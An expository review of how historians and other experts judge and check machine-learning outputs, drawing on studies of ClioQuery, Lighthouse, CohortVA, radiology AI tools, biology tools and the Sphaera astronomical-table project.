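# How experts come to trust machine-learning outputs they must check: source access, provenance, cross-checking and steering in history and other research fields

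## Why historians and other experts hesitate to rely on automated analysis

Historians increasingly use machine learning to transcribe, sort, date and summarise the material they study. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some systems turn images of handwriting or print into searchable text. Others pick out the names of people and places, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will attempt almost any of these jobs on request. Weber (2024) points out in *On the Historiographic Authority of Machine Learning Systems* that even a doctoral student can now study long runs of legal records that nobody could work through entirely by hand.

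Henriot (2025), a historian of China who has worked with language models since early 2023, argues in *The AI-Augmented Research Process* that historians should check every AI-generated translation, summary or extracted record by hand, and that they remain responsible for any argument they build on it. Experts who check everything save little time, but without checks they would publish the machine's mistakes. Designers of research software have proposed features that might make checking faster, such as links to the original sources, records of where each value came from, comparison with a second reading, and ways to steer the analysis. Whether these features help depends on what the experts are worried about.

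### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that a system, or one of its outputs, is dependable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire or interview. Reliance is what the user does with an output, whether accepting, correcting or rejecting it. People can report little trust in a system and still rely on it heavily. For example, someone may complain about a search engine but read only its first page of results.

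Suppose a model transcribes 100 names from a parish register and gets 90 of them right. Anna copies all 100 into her database, including all ten wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is called over-reliance. Ben distrusts machines, so he ignores the transcription and reads the register from scratch. He avoids the model's ten mistakes but redoes 90 readings that were already correct. Clara compares each name with the page image, correcting eight mistakes and missing two.

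The model then transcribes a water-damaged register and gets only 60 names right. Trust is warranted when it depends on how reliable the output is, so that it would fall if the output got worse. Clara's trust will fall because she will be correcting about every third name. Anna's will not, because nothing in her routine would reveal the change. Ben has the same low opinion of this transcription as he had of the good one.

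Knowing the model's average accuracy does not help a historian much either, because the historian needs to know which outputs are wrong. Someone who knew that the first transcription was 90 per cent accurate, and therefore accepted 90 of its 100 names at random, would still let in about nine of the ten errors.

Trust can also rise without becoming more warranted. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones.

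### How historians establish a claim

Historians use source criticism to decide how much they can rely on a document. They ask who wrote it, when, for whom, and what the writer stood to gain. They also ask whether the writer saw the events or heard about them later, and whether the document is the original or a copy. A police report on a strike, for example, is better evidence of what the police chose to record than of what the strikers wanted.

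The resulting claim then has to hold up when other people check it. The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) asks historians to leave a clear trail. Footnotes let readers retrace an argument step by step, go to the documents and judge whether they support the author's interpretation. Historians should also note any changes they make to a source and include evidence against their own interpretation.

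An accurate quotation can still mislead, so historians want to see whole documents in context. The Columbia University Department of History tells its graduate students that historical work relies on individual scholars encountering primary sources directly. *CLIOQUERY* (Handler, Mahyar and O'Connor, 2021) quotes a historian who treated an article's position in the newspaper, and whatever surrounded it, as part of the evidence.

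In practice, historians don't check everything. Weber observes that they treat expert transcriptions as correct and keep using very old editions with known problems of method, because they respect the editors' expertise and trust themselves to notice mistakes as they work. Their hesitation about machine output therefore looks more like doubt about whether the usual ways of noticing mistakes still work than a demand for perfection.

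### Where automated analysis breaks the trail

Transcription matters most, because every later step depends on it. Developers usually report a character error rate, the share of characters that differ from a correct reading. At 2 per cent, a page of 2,000 characters contains 40 wrong ones. Few historians will mind if these are commas and doubled letters, but if they are digits in dates and sums of money, the page may be useless to an economic historian. The rate is the same in both cases because, as Weber notes, it does not show how the errors are distributed. A tool called CERberus sorts errors into missing, surplus and misread characters and shows which letters a model tends to confuse. But it needs a correct transcription of the same text, which a historian working with unread documents does not have.

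Some errors are also much easier to see than others. Aydin and colleagues show samples of the output that commercial text-recognition software produced from their archive. The software recognised the characters of a handwritten document poorly and returned an incomplete text for a printed one. A reader who sees garbled words knows to check the original page, but has no such cue when a paragraph is missing from a text that reads well.

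Extraction separates passages from their context. Some digital projects store their findings as "factoids", Michele Pasin and John Bradley's term for short statements about a person, taken from a source and stored as subject, predicate and object. Weber points out that this method postpones verification and that factoids may contradict one another. In a database, "Jean Martin was a thief" looks the same whether it came from a court's verdict or a quarrel between neighbours. Summaries can cause similar problems, and Henriot warns that they may drop a critical qualifier or shift the tone of a record. OER Project (2026), which writes for history teachers, adds that polished AI summaries make information look more settled than it is, because they rarely include the "possiblys" and "mights" that historians use to mark doubt.

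A historian who doubts a colleague's reading can ask how the colleague arrived at it, but *Towards Interactive and Social Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Digital History* (Albrecht, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2024) describes current machine-learning models as black boxes, whose workings the user cannot inspect. It adds that for many tasks in digital history, nobody has a correct answer to compare the output with.

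The University of Washington Department of History's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) adds two longer-term worries. Models can only work on digitised sources, so research that relies on them will drift towards those sources, in ways the committee expects to be hard to predict. And historians who hand over transcription and translation may lose the skills through which they come to know an archive, or never acquire them. This would also make checking harder, because a graduate student who never learned to read the handwriting cannot tell a good transcription from a bad one. The committee accepts that AI has value for some parts of research and thinks that opting out is no longer possible. It also makes a larger claim, that language models cannot mount novel arguments and that expecting historical work from them is a category error. The practical worries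 do not depend on that claim, because readers would still want to retrace the steps of a model that argued brilliantly.

### What historians asked for: the ClioQuery interviews

Before settling on a design for ClioQuery, a search system for newspaper archives, Handler and colleagues set out to learn what historians needed. Over three months they interviewed five people: a doctoral candidate in history, a junior academic in American studies, two librarians and an archivist. Four of the interviews lasted an hour and one lasted half an hour. The sample was small, but the team also drew on six earlier studies that had surveyed or interviewed 1,002 historians in total.

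The best-known preference in this material, for page images over transcripts, comes from those earlier studies, not the five interviews. One historian wanted to see an image of the original especially when nobody had described the rules used for the transcription. A transcriber may modernise spelling, expand abbreviations or skip a crossed-out line, and a reader who doesn't know the rules can't tell which features come from the document and which from the transcriber. Another of the studies asked 278 historians about searching, and 70 per cent said they would rather spend time weeding out irrelevant material than risk missing something relevant.

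The five interviewees had similar concerns. The archivist's great fear was that a search would miss a crucial item, because the researcher would have no way of knowing it existed. This made it hard to win support for the team's early prototype, which used a standard summarisation method to pick the four most "important" articles from the hundreds in *The New York Times* that mentioned the Haitian president Jean-Bertrand Aristide between May 1993 and June 1995. One of the librarians, who holds a doctorate in history, strongly disliked it: "I need to know what is included and why." The archivist saw a different prototype, which displayed every mention of the name. When one of the researchers asked whether it showed too much, the archivist thought it was good, though the snippets needed more context.

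The designers therefore stopped trying to choose what the user should see. The finished system finds every article that contains the user's search word and lists them by date, not relevance. Under each headline it shows one sentence containing the word, and a click brings up all the others in that article. To fit a sentence on one line, the software analyses its grammar and deletes one or two clauses, never one that contains the search word. If that fails, it shows the text on either side of the word. Another click opens the full article with the sentence highlighted. In the team's own example, a search for articles that mention both Ronald Reagan and the Salvadoran leader José Napoleón Duarte returned 239 documents, and the shortened sentences contained 87 per cent fewer words and punctuation marks than the full articles. Importantly, the text shown is the newspaper's own. Handler and colleagues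 contrast this with summaries written by a model, which a reader cannot match against a passage in the source.

ClioQuery can miss mentions because it matches exact strings. A search for "Reagan" will not find an article that calls him only by his nickname, "Dutch". But not every expert insists on seeing every mention. The team held hour-long sessions with five other experts, each of whom spent half an hour investigating a question with ClioQuery. One felt no obligation to look at everything and relied on relevance ranking in large databases, because there was too much to read otherwise. Another had long used the search page of *The New York Times* without knowing how it ordered its results, and guessed that it went by number of views. A third objected even to ClioQuery's shortened sentences, since a historian can't take things out of context. Handler and colleagues suggest that either people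 describe their ideals in interviews but work to deadlines in practice, or historians simply differ. In both cases, what historians say about trust doesn't reliably predict what they rely on.

The team also ran an experiment with 121 online workers rather than historians. Each had six minutes with twelve editorials about Robert Mugabe, the Zimbabwean leader, and then identified which of eight facts the editorials had reported. Those who used ClioQuery got about 0.4 more answers right on average than those who used an ordinary keyword search, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). This is modest evidence that the design helps people find and remember what a newspaper printed. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a misleading snippet.

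### Why "ground truth" sounds odd to a historian

Aydin and colleagues, a team of historians, librarians and computer scientists at the University of South Carolina, built Lighthouse, a chatbot that answers questions from more than 18,000 primary sources on the civil rights movement in the state. They argue that the machine-learning concept of "ground truth" is foreign to professional historians. The term means the answers that developers treat as correct and score a system against. They write that historians doubt anyone can reach a final answer on a historical topic, and expect their field to advance dialectically, with later historians drawing new accounts from earlier ones that seem to contradict each other but may both hold some truth.

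The paper's subject is the civil rights movement, and historians still disagree about when it began. An answer key that gave 1954 would count one side's answer as an error. The traditional story runs from the school desegregation ruling of 1954 to the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In 2005 the historian Jacquelyn Dowd Hall argued for a "long" civil rights movement. Events in South Carolina support her argument, with major lawsuits in the late 1940s and some of the movement's deadliest violence in 1968.

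This point applies strongly to questions of interpretation but only weakly to questions such as which letters are on a page or who wrote a book. The American Historical Association counts conflicting perspectives among the truths of history, but it denies that this makes all interpretations equally valid or facts unimportant. The shortage that Albrecht and colleagues describe is therefore a separate problem. A faded line of handwriting usually has a correct reading that nobody has written down yet. More labour can supply that reading, but it will not produce an agreed starting date for the civil rights movement.

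Lighthouse has this difficulty too. To test it on subjective questions, the team collected answers from independent experts and aggregated them into a "gold standard", which still serves as a ground truth. The team leaves support for several perspectives at once to future work. They predict that historians will let a chatbot do certain jobs, such as noticing patterns of language that a human reader might miss, but will still want to examine the original documents because their professional standards require it. The team offers this as a description of the profession, not as a survey finding.

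### One book, four answers

*The Presence of Absence*, published by the historian Lorna Waddington in November 2026, describes a small case that illustrates these worries. Waddington asked ChatGPT for the exact publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. The first answer named Julius Streicher, the publisher, as the author; Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. In the same session, ChatGPT cited a reference to the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and Waddington found the entry there. In a later session, it said Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third, it supplied a link to what it described as a scholarly resource, but the link led to a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to the publisher as a martyr.

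All four outputs came in the same confident tone. Waddington could sort them because she already knew the material, and she concludes that "the failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool." A student might have accepted the wrong author, found no diary entry and bookmarked propaganda. Nothing on the screen separates the good lead from the bad ones, so the student has no way to match trust to reliability.

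These are selected sessions, and Waddington gives no count of how often the tools were right. The essay reports failures from seven chatbots, including omissions, refusals to read standard documents, misdescribed images and invented attributions. One chatbot attributed a passage of *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart. Asking chatbots to explain their failures did not help much, because Waddington found the explanations no more reliable than the rest of their output. Yet over two and a half years, the technology has helped her build archival databases in days instead of months and led her to Japanese foreign ministry records that she had not known about. The diary entry is also a reason not to distrust everything a chatbot produces, since a historian who gave up after the first mistake would never have learned of the entry.

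### Radiologists hesitate too

Historians have their own reasons for caution, but doctors who read medical scans behave in much the same way. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, with more than 500 hours of observation over ten months, starting in 2019. In each department, the radiologist formed a judgment alone before looking at the result from an AI tool. The results came without explanations, and in most of the cases observed they differed from the radiologist's judgment.

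Only the radiologists who looked for lung cancer regularly changed their minds because of the tool. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, altered the contrast and pulled up the patient's older images. One of them rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to the diagnosis. The breast radiologists, who each read over 100 cases a day at less than three minutes apiece, glanced at the marks and mostly dismissed them. The radiologists who estimate the age of children's bones from hand x-rays mostly did the same with the tool's results. They work in whole years, and results like "11 years 8 months" baffled them. When they disagreed with the tool, they could only go back to the same x-ray and the same textbook, where they seldom learned anything new.

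All three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why one group used its tool and the others did not. The lung radiologists had plenty of other evidence to compare with the tool's suggestion. Lebovitz and colleagues think this mattered, along with time pressure and whether the tool relieved a doubt the doctors already had. We can't tell from three departments in one hospital how much each factor contributed, but the study suggests that experts will work with a system they cannot see into, provided they can check its output.

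### The opposing worry: experts who reject good outputs

Some people think the greater danger now is too much caution. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar describes the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence" and says it is missing out on AI's full potential. The tools have also improved since 2019, and according to Knowable Magazine, AI now matches or exceeds the performance of human radiologists. If so, a doctor who dismisses its results out of habit will sometimes reject a correct diagnosis.

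The same argument applies to history, with lower stakes. Henriot argues that historians should learn to use these tools because digitised sources already exceed what anyone can read closely, so a historian who refuses the tools gives up most of the record. Weber also finds the standard somewhat lopsided. Historians have always transcribed only as carefully as their question required, yet a project with a good character error rate still has to justify every possible mistake, even though the text is usually quite readable. One reason for this imbalance has little to do with machines. Reviewers can blame an author for a false claim in print, but they don't criticise a historian for a document the historian never found.

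It is harder to establish how often experts reject correct outputs. In the hospital study, a breast radiologist called a patient back about a suspicious area that the AI tool had not marked. A week later, a colleague looked at the new images and judged the area benign. The tool may have been right not to mark it, and the extra appointment may have been unnecessary. But Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term record of the patients' health, so they could not tell whether doctors who ignored the tool were protecting their patients or failing them.

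## CohortVA: historians trace, steer and cross-check groups of historical figures

The lung radiologists in the hospital study could use a tool whose workings they couldn't see, partly because they could compare its suggestions with other evidence. CohortVA is meant to give historians a similar way to check results. It picks groups of people out of a large biographical database, shows the reasons for each choice, and lets the historian change the result. In *CohortVA*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2022) describe how they designed it with five historians over two years. They also list four ways to raise historians' confidence in such software, which together cover source links, records of earlier steps, cross-checking and steering.

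### Finding a group among half a million people

Historians call this kind of research prosopography. They study a group of people to find out what the members had in common, such as a home region, a teacher or a type of career. Charles Beard's study of the American founders, for example, drew attention to the personal financial interests they shared and set off a wide debate about the Constitution.

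Zhang and colleagues call the set of people a cohort and their shared traits its concept. Historians often start with only a rough idea of either. They may all agree that a school of thought existed, but they need to know which traits count before they can list its members, and they choose those traits partly by looking at who is already on the list. So they go back and forth between the two, and the team's collaborators said that checking a single hypothesis sometimes takes months of reading.

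CohortVA draws on the China Biographical Database, which covers more than 500,000 people from the seventh to the nineteenth century. Historians entered and checked its records. The number of records per person varies widely, from about five to 500.

### How CohortVA proposes a group

The historian starts by supplying a set of figures. This can be a list of names, one person and their contacts, or everyone who meets a condition, such as living under a certain dynasty or having a certain occupation. Skilled users can also write their own search expressions.

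The software then looks for traits that people in the starting set share. It works from about a million short statements generated from the database, such as that the poet and official Zhang Jiuling served as a prefectural aide in Jingzhou in 737. It extracts six types of feature from them: periods, places, government offices, relationships, well-connected individuals, and other features, such as writings and occasions. An individual becomes a feature if more than 30 per cent of the starting set have a link to him. The software can also combine features, so that "Jingzhou" and "737" become "in Jingzhou in 737".

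Many of these features overlap, because the pupils of a famous teacher will often have lived near him too. CohortVA measures the overlap between two features, f and g, with a formula called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(f, g) = log [ p(f, g) / (p(f) × p(g)) ]

Here p(f) is the share of people who have feature f, and p(f, g) is the share who have both f and g. If a tenth of the people have each feature and the two are unrelated, about 1 per cent will have both. If 5 per cent have both, the ratio inside the brackets is 5, and the features overlap heavily. The software searches for five features that overlap little with one another but strongly with the rest of the list. Several sets of five may do this about equally well, so the historian gets several candidate groups. For each chosen feature, the software also keeps the two most similar features as possible substitutes.

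Finally, it scores every person:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅

Each v is the share of a person's statements that contain one of the five features, and each w is that feature's weight. The model learns the weights by using the starting set as examples of members. People who score above 1.0 join the group, those between 0.5 and 1.0 become candidates, and the software leaves out the rest. The same rules apply to people in the starting set, who can lose their places.

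Because the score is a simple sum, the historian can see how much each feature contributed to it. This also makes it easier to spot that a person can score high because the database holds very few statements about him. Suppose links to a certain philosopher have a weight of 3. A man with ten statements, four of which mention the philosopher, gets 1.2 (3 × 4/10) from that feature alone, which is enough to include him in the group. Another man with 200 statements, 40 of which mention the philosopher, gets only 0.6 (3 × 40/200), although the database records ten times as many links.

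### What the historian can change and trace

The historian can swap a feature for one of its substitutes, change a weight with a slider, or move people in and out of the group by hand. Pressing "update" makes the software start again from the corrected group, which often brings up new features. To help with these decisions, CohortVA shows the recorded events in each person's life on a timeline and a map, and uses a grid to show who had dealings with whom.

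CohortVA's provenance view keeps the successive versions of a group. For each version it lists the features, the number of people in the group and the number who changed, so the historian can go back and try something else. This history of the analysis differs from a record of where each value in a database came from, such as the one kept by a project on Havana's prison registers. The entries preserve the outcome of a decision but not the reasoning, so a historian who returns after six months can see that someone left the group in version three but may have forgotten why.

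To check a person's place in the group, the historian goes from the score to the features that produced it, then to the events behind those features, and finally to the person's profile, which links to the original material outside the system.

### From 588 Neo-Confucians to 23

In one of the paper's two case studies, a doctoral student used CohortVA to check a group already known from traditional research, the Neo-Confucians of the Song dynasty (960–1279), who reworked Confucian philosophy. A search for the dynasty and the school returned 588 people. Most of the features the software found related to Zhu Xi, the movement's best-known thinker, so the student chose a candidate group built around him.

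One of its five features, "Song dynasty", was useless for telling these people apart, so the student replaced it with "Fujian Lu", the region where Zhu Xi grew up and later taught for forty years. The student then removed the 226 people with the lowest scores after finding that they had rarely written anything or taken part in scholarly events.

The top of the list contained leading Neo-Confucians, including Zhu Xi and Lu Jiuyuan, but also a few people who did not belong. One was Xin Qiji, who had done nothing to spread the philosophy. The grid of relationships showed that Xin had close political ties to Zhu Xi, which explained the mistake. The student checked the events of Xin's life and removed him. The student also removed 337 people with fewer than 100 recorded events, to concentrate on the central figures.

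After an update, the software suggested more specific features, including ritual texts and the years 1178 to 1181. All the events in that period involved Zhu Xi, who rebuilt a famous academy in 1179. The student exported the final group of 23 members and planned to compare it with local chronicles and published research.

The case shows that a historian can find a wrong inclusion and understand how it came about. But the student needed knowledge of the subject to recognise that Xin Qiji didn't belong, much as Waddington did to recognise the chatbot's mistakes about *Der Giftpilz*. The case provides less evidence about wrong exclusions. The two large cuts account for 563 of the 588 people, and the second removed people for having few records. A village teacher who devoted his life to Zhu Xi's ideas could easily have been among them. Leaving him out may be fine in a study of leading figures,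 but it could matter a great deal in a study of how the ideas spread, which the student wanted to do next.

Some of the confirmation was also circular. The student had already made Fujian one of the criteria for selecting the group, yet Zhang and colleagues write that the map proved Fujian's importance because most of the group's events clustered there.

### Eight historians, 85 minutes each

Zhang and colleagues then held sessions with eight historians (three professors and five people they describe as PhDs). Five of the eight were the collaborators who had worked on the design, and three of those five were in charge of the China Biographical Database. The other three had never used CohortVA, and two of them worked mainly with paper documents. None of the eight was an author of the paper.

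Each session began with 20 minutes of training. The historians then explored the system for 45 minutes with no set tasks, thinking aloud as they worked. For the last 20 minutes, they answered questions about how effective the approach was, how reliable the results were and how easy the system was to use. No group of historians did the same work without CohortVA for comparison.

All eight said that the approach could benefit their research, and five said it would make them much more efficient. Two praised the links to original material, but six complained that the system relied on a single data source. One of the historians who preferred traditional methods was interested in using CohortVA to explore unfamiliar areas. This is a natural but risky use, because a historian working in an unfamiliar area would be less likely to recognise another case like Xin Qiji's.

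### Four ways to raise confidence

Zhang and colleagues organise their advice around four things a historian might trust: the method, the process, the result and the data.

Historians gain confidence in the method when it reproduces groups that scholars already accept, as in the Neo-Confucian case. In *Supporting Expert Close Analysis of Historical Scientific Writings*, McNutt, Kim and colleagues (2020) recommend a similar approach for texts, which they call "near-by reading": computer analysis of a work the scholar already knows well. They give the example of a word count showing that "she" is relatively rare in *Macbeth* compared with Shakespeare's other plays. This often surprises scholars who think of the play as centred on Lady Macbeth, but they know the text well enough to investigate. Historians can likewise investigate surprising results about a group they know well. However, such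 a group is also likely to be well documented, so success with it may not carry over to obscure people with five records each.

The team recommends letting historians steer the results in small steps. In CohortVA, they do this by choosing substitute features, moving sliders and correcting the list. Because each round changes only a little, they can work out why the new result differs from the old one. One professor also valued the provenance view for tracing earlier steps and adjusting hypotheses. After several rounds, however, the group may reflect the historian's own assumptions and then seem to confirm them. It takes experiments, such as those with pathologists, to show whether steering helps people catch mistakes.

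Historians gain confidence in the result by cross-checking the software's choices against the timeline, the map, the grid and the life events. They can use these views to catch a bad inference from good records, as happened with Xin Qiji. The views are much less useful for catching a bad record, because they all draw on the same database. If the database has confused two men of the same name and credited one with the other's letters, the same mistake will affect that man's score, the grid and the timeline, so comparing them won't reveal it. For this reason, the historians who asked for more data sources were right to do so.

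The advice for the data is to link to the original documents. Historians can then check the database against its sources and may find an error that every view repeats. But a link only helps if somebody clicks on it, and historians are unlikely to open the profile of a person the software has left out.

### Historians who prefer definite evidence

Zhang and colleagues also report that some historians (they don't say how many) are "conservative about probabilistic inference and favor definite evidence". They conclude that designers should be cautious about displaying uncertainty.

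This advice could backfire. CohortVA's score can go above 1, so it isn't a probability, but it similarly turns graded evidence into a yes or a no: a score of 1.01 makes someone a member, while 0.99 makes them a candidate. A plain list of members would look more definite but hide how close some of the decisions were.

More recent interviews suggest that hidden uncertainty is a large part of what historians dislike. In *How Historians Use Visualization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 historians about charts, maps and network diagrams in general. One warned that readers may take a precise-looking picture of uncertain data as settled fact. Two objected to diagrams that measure the strength of a relationship by, for example, how often people dined together, because these present a debatable theory of society as objective fact. CohortVA relied on a similarly debatable assumption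 when it took Xin Qiji's political ties to Zhu Xi as a sign that he belonged to the school.

Two of the interviewees, one of whom works with the China Biographical Database, insisted that readers be able to trace every element of a picture back to a source. The interviewees disagreed about algorithms. One saw large-scale computation as a way to reduce human bias, while two others thought that an algorithm's assumptions are harder to question than a historian's. CohortVA can partly accommodate historians who want definite evidence, because they can treat the score as a suggestion about whom to read about next and base their decisions on the recorded events.

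### What the praise is worth

The sessions are good evidence of what historians value in a system like CohortVA, but weak evidence that their trust in it was warranted. Five of the eight had helped to shape it, and people tend to favour a design when its designer is asking the questions. In *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012), a study of human–computer interaction (HCI), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues carried out 450 interviews in Bangalore. People were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Professors of Chinese history may be less inclined to please an interviewer, so the figure may not apply to them, but the pressure is similar. For the same reason, the historians' complaints about the single data source are more convincing than their compliments.

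A bigger problem is that nobody counted mistakes. The team did not plant errors in the results to see whether the historians would notice them, or check the final groups against an independent list. The student caught Xin Qiji and a few others, but we don't know how many of the 23 remaining people were wrong, or how many of the 563 should have stayed.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their claim about trust needs a quantitative evaluation. They suggest measuring how long historians take to decide and how often they comply with the system's recommendations. Compliance measures reliance, however, so a historian who accepted every recommendation, including Xin Qiji, would get a perfect score. A more informative test would add ten outsiders to a group, remove ten real members, and count how many of the twenty changes historians found with and without each feature.

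The gap extended beyond CohortVA. In the same year, *An Interdisciplinary Perspective on Evaluation and Experimental Design for Visual Text Analytics* (Kucher, Sultanum and colleagues, 2022) listed the effect of model errors on users' trust among the things the field still needed to measure.

### Biologists were more certain, but were they right?

An earlier study, *Familiarity Vs Trust* (2017), quantified experts' trust. Dasgupta, Lee and colleagues recruited 34 staff and interns with a background in biology and computing at an American national laboratory. Scientists often prefer the methods they know, and the team tested whether a carefully designed new tool could overcome that preference.

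All the participants analysed the same data, protein measurements from the ovarian tumours of 174 women. Eighteen used Active Data Biology, a visual tool that was new to them. It runs statistical tests automatically, describes them on the screen and looks up related publications. The other 16 used whatever tools they liked, such as Excel or the programming language R. Three of the six tasks involved finding information, such as the median age of a group of patients. The other three required interpretation, such as deciding whether tumours collected at one location had biased the results. After each task, participants rated how certain they were of their answer, from 1 to 5, and this rating was the study's measure of trust.

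The group with the new tool averaged 3.43, compared with 2.98 for the group with familiar methods, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). Participants skipped the task or reported uncertainty in 18.5 per cent of cases with the new tool and 41.7 per cent with the familiar methods. The difference was clear for interpretation (p = 0.048) but not for finding information. These scientists were therefore able to trust a tool that was unfamiliar to them.

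Dasgupta and colleagues expected experienced scientists to trust conventional methods more, but they found no significant effect of experience within either the group using the new tool or the group using familiar methods. When they compared the two groups, only participants with less than four and a half years in biology were significantly more certain with the new tool. This comparison is shaky because only five of these less experienced participants used familiar methods. Still, it is a little worrying if the extra certainty came mainly from the people least able to notice a bad result.

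Dasgupta and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct. The biologists may have been more certain because the tool helped them get the right answer, or because it produced wrong answers that looked professional. The researchers measured confidence because biological data can be interpreted in different ways, often with no agreed answer. That is a fair reason for the harder tasks, but a median age has one correct value. They leave over-trust to future research.

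One experienced participant, who had used Excel for the tasks and then tried the new tool, wanted time to check its statistical tests before fully trusting it. The same person said of its speed, "I almost couldn't afford not to use it." Busy experts who feel this way may come to rely on a tool before they have decided whether to trust it.

### Newer systems measure accuracy

*HPC-Vis* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier CohortVA paper, describes a system for studying groups of Chinese painters. The team tested it on 24 people, including graduate students, amateur enthusiasts and four art historians who had helped design it. After everyone had practised with the system, half of them used it for 12 tasks with definite answers, such as deciding which painters belonged in a group. The other half did the same tasks with spreadsheets and a standard network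 diagram. HPC-Vis users were faster and more accurate on all four types of task.

This is better evidence than praise, because a participant could be confident and still get a task wrong. But the experiment did not include deliberately wrong labels or recommendations, so it did not test whether people would notice an error in the system itself. A language model had extracted the painters' styles from historical texts, with limited human checking.

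*AI Historian* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the output of a system that dates events in the lives of historical figures and links each date to its source sentence and the reasoning behind it. Historians can revise a date and give their reasons, which the system keeps with the sentence. The team tested it on 244 date ranges from modern Chinese translations of the *Records of the Grand Historian*, a history of early China. They counted the months that the system's and the experts' ranges shared for each sentence, then divided the total by the total number of months that either covered. If the experts say March to June and the system says May to August, they share two months out of six, or 33 per cent. The system scored 86.2 per cent and took 14 minutes, while people working without it scored 81.3 per cent and took an hour and a half.

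The system scored 100 per cent on the test passages that it could date from a single biography, but 71.2 per cent when it had to work out whether two biographies described the same event. People working alone scored 67.1 per cent on that second task. A historian with limited time should therefore start by checking the dates that depend on matching events across two biographies. Lu and colleagues did not test whether historians who follow the links back to the sentences spot the wrong dates.

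## The Sphaera textbooks: splitting a model into steps a historian can check

CohortVA uses a database that historians had already checked. The Sphaera project, at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, had to extract its data from images of old printed pages. Its historians wanted to know which of thousands of astronomical tables resembled one another, but they could not check every match by hand. So they and their computer-science colleagues split the job into small steps and tested each one.

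### 359 editions of one textbook

In the thirteenth century, Johannes de Sacrobosco wrote the *Tractatus de sphaera*, a short introduction to astronomy that put the Earth at the centre of the cosmos. First-year students at almost every European university had to study it. Later authors and printers added commentaries, diagrams and, increasingly, numerical tables. In *Historical insights at scale* (2024), Eberle, Büttner and colleagues studied 359 editions of textbooks based on the *Tractatus*, about 76,000 pages printed between 1472 and 1650. At a typical print run of 1,000 copies, some 350,000 of these books were in circulation.

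Before algebraic formulas became common, astronomers used tables to express mathematical relations. By tracing where and when each table appeared, the team hoped to learn how mathematical astronomy spread among ordinary students, the potential readers of Copernicus and Galileo.

Numerical tables appear on 9,793 of the pages, making nearly 48 million pairs to compare. Comparing even one pair can require an expert. An earlier version of the paper, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues' *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), gives the example of two tables of the Sun's distance from the celestial equator. Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician, gave one value per degree on a single page, while the Jesuit Christophorus Clavius gave twelve per degree over nine pages. For the first degree, Finé has 23 minutes and 22 seconds and Clavius has 24 minutes.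 Rounding Finé's figure would give 23 minutes, so although the tables express the same relation, they come from separate calculations.

### From digits to tables

One way to automate such comparisons is to train a model on many pairs of tables that experts have already judged, but no such collection existed and very few people could produce one. Almost anyone can label a single digit, so the team's method, which they call "atomization-recomposition", starts with digits.

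The team trained an image classifier to find the tables, then checked its suggestions by hand, including pages to which it had given a low probability. They labelled 2,494 printed numbers, containing 5,208 digits, and took them from many printers because each had his own type. A neural network trained on these digits produces a map of the page for each digit from 0 to 9, with high values wherever that digit seems to appear.

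The software then combines digits into pairs. To find "25", it shifts the map for 5 slightly to the left, lays it over the map for 2, and keeps the smaller of the two values at each point:

a₂₅ = min(a₂, shifted a₅)

The result is high only where a 2 has a 5 directly to its right. This step follows a fixed rule and needs no training, so the software can find "25" even if the labelled examples contain only "12" and "51". There are 100 possible pairs, from 00 to 99, and the team added ten features for digits that stand alone.

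Finally, the software counts how often each of these 110 features occurs on a page, regardless of position. The same table will produce similar counts in a different typeface or arrangement of columns. To compare pages A and B, it multiplies their counts for each feature and adds up the results:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₁₀b₁₁₀

Suppose page A contains "12" three times and "30" twice, while page B contains each once. Their similarity is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. A page that contains only "45" scores zero with both. The version that performed best uses the square roots of the counts, so that very common pairs don't dominate the score. The software can sort all the pages into clusters or find the closest matches to a table that a historian supplies.

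This method discards a lot of information. The number 4125 becomes "41", "12" and "25", with no record that they came from the same number. Eberle and colleagues kept only what they needed to find similar tables, and they accept that the model will never represent a table's astronomical meaning. The model could easily place Finé's and Clavius's tables far apart, since most of the printed numbers differ.

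### Testing each step

Splitting a model into small parts reduces the number of labels it needs, because a labelled digit helps with every table containing that digit, while a judgment about two tables mainly concerns those two. It also makes faults easier to locate, because if a page ends up in the wrong cluster, a historian can check the digits the software found for misreadings.

The network identified 96 per cent of the test digits correctly. A version trained only on digits did about as well on that test, but on whole pages almost 60 per cent of its response fell on letters, geometric drawings and other things that were not digits. The team would have missed this problem if they had looked only at test accuracy. They measured it using 11 varied pages on which they had marked every digit. Adding examples of non-digits to the training data cut the share to 9 per cent.

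Eberle and colleagues used the same 11 pages to test the counts of digit pairs. The average correlation with the true counts (1 would be a perfect match in pattern) was 0.84 on pages with few numbers and 0.93 on the fullest pages. An existing text-recognition program for Latin scored 0.76 and 0.49 respectively. A high correlation doesn't rule out errors, because it would be 1 even if the software missed exactly half the occurrences of every pair.

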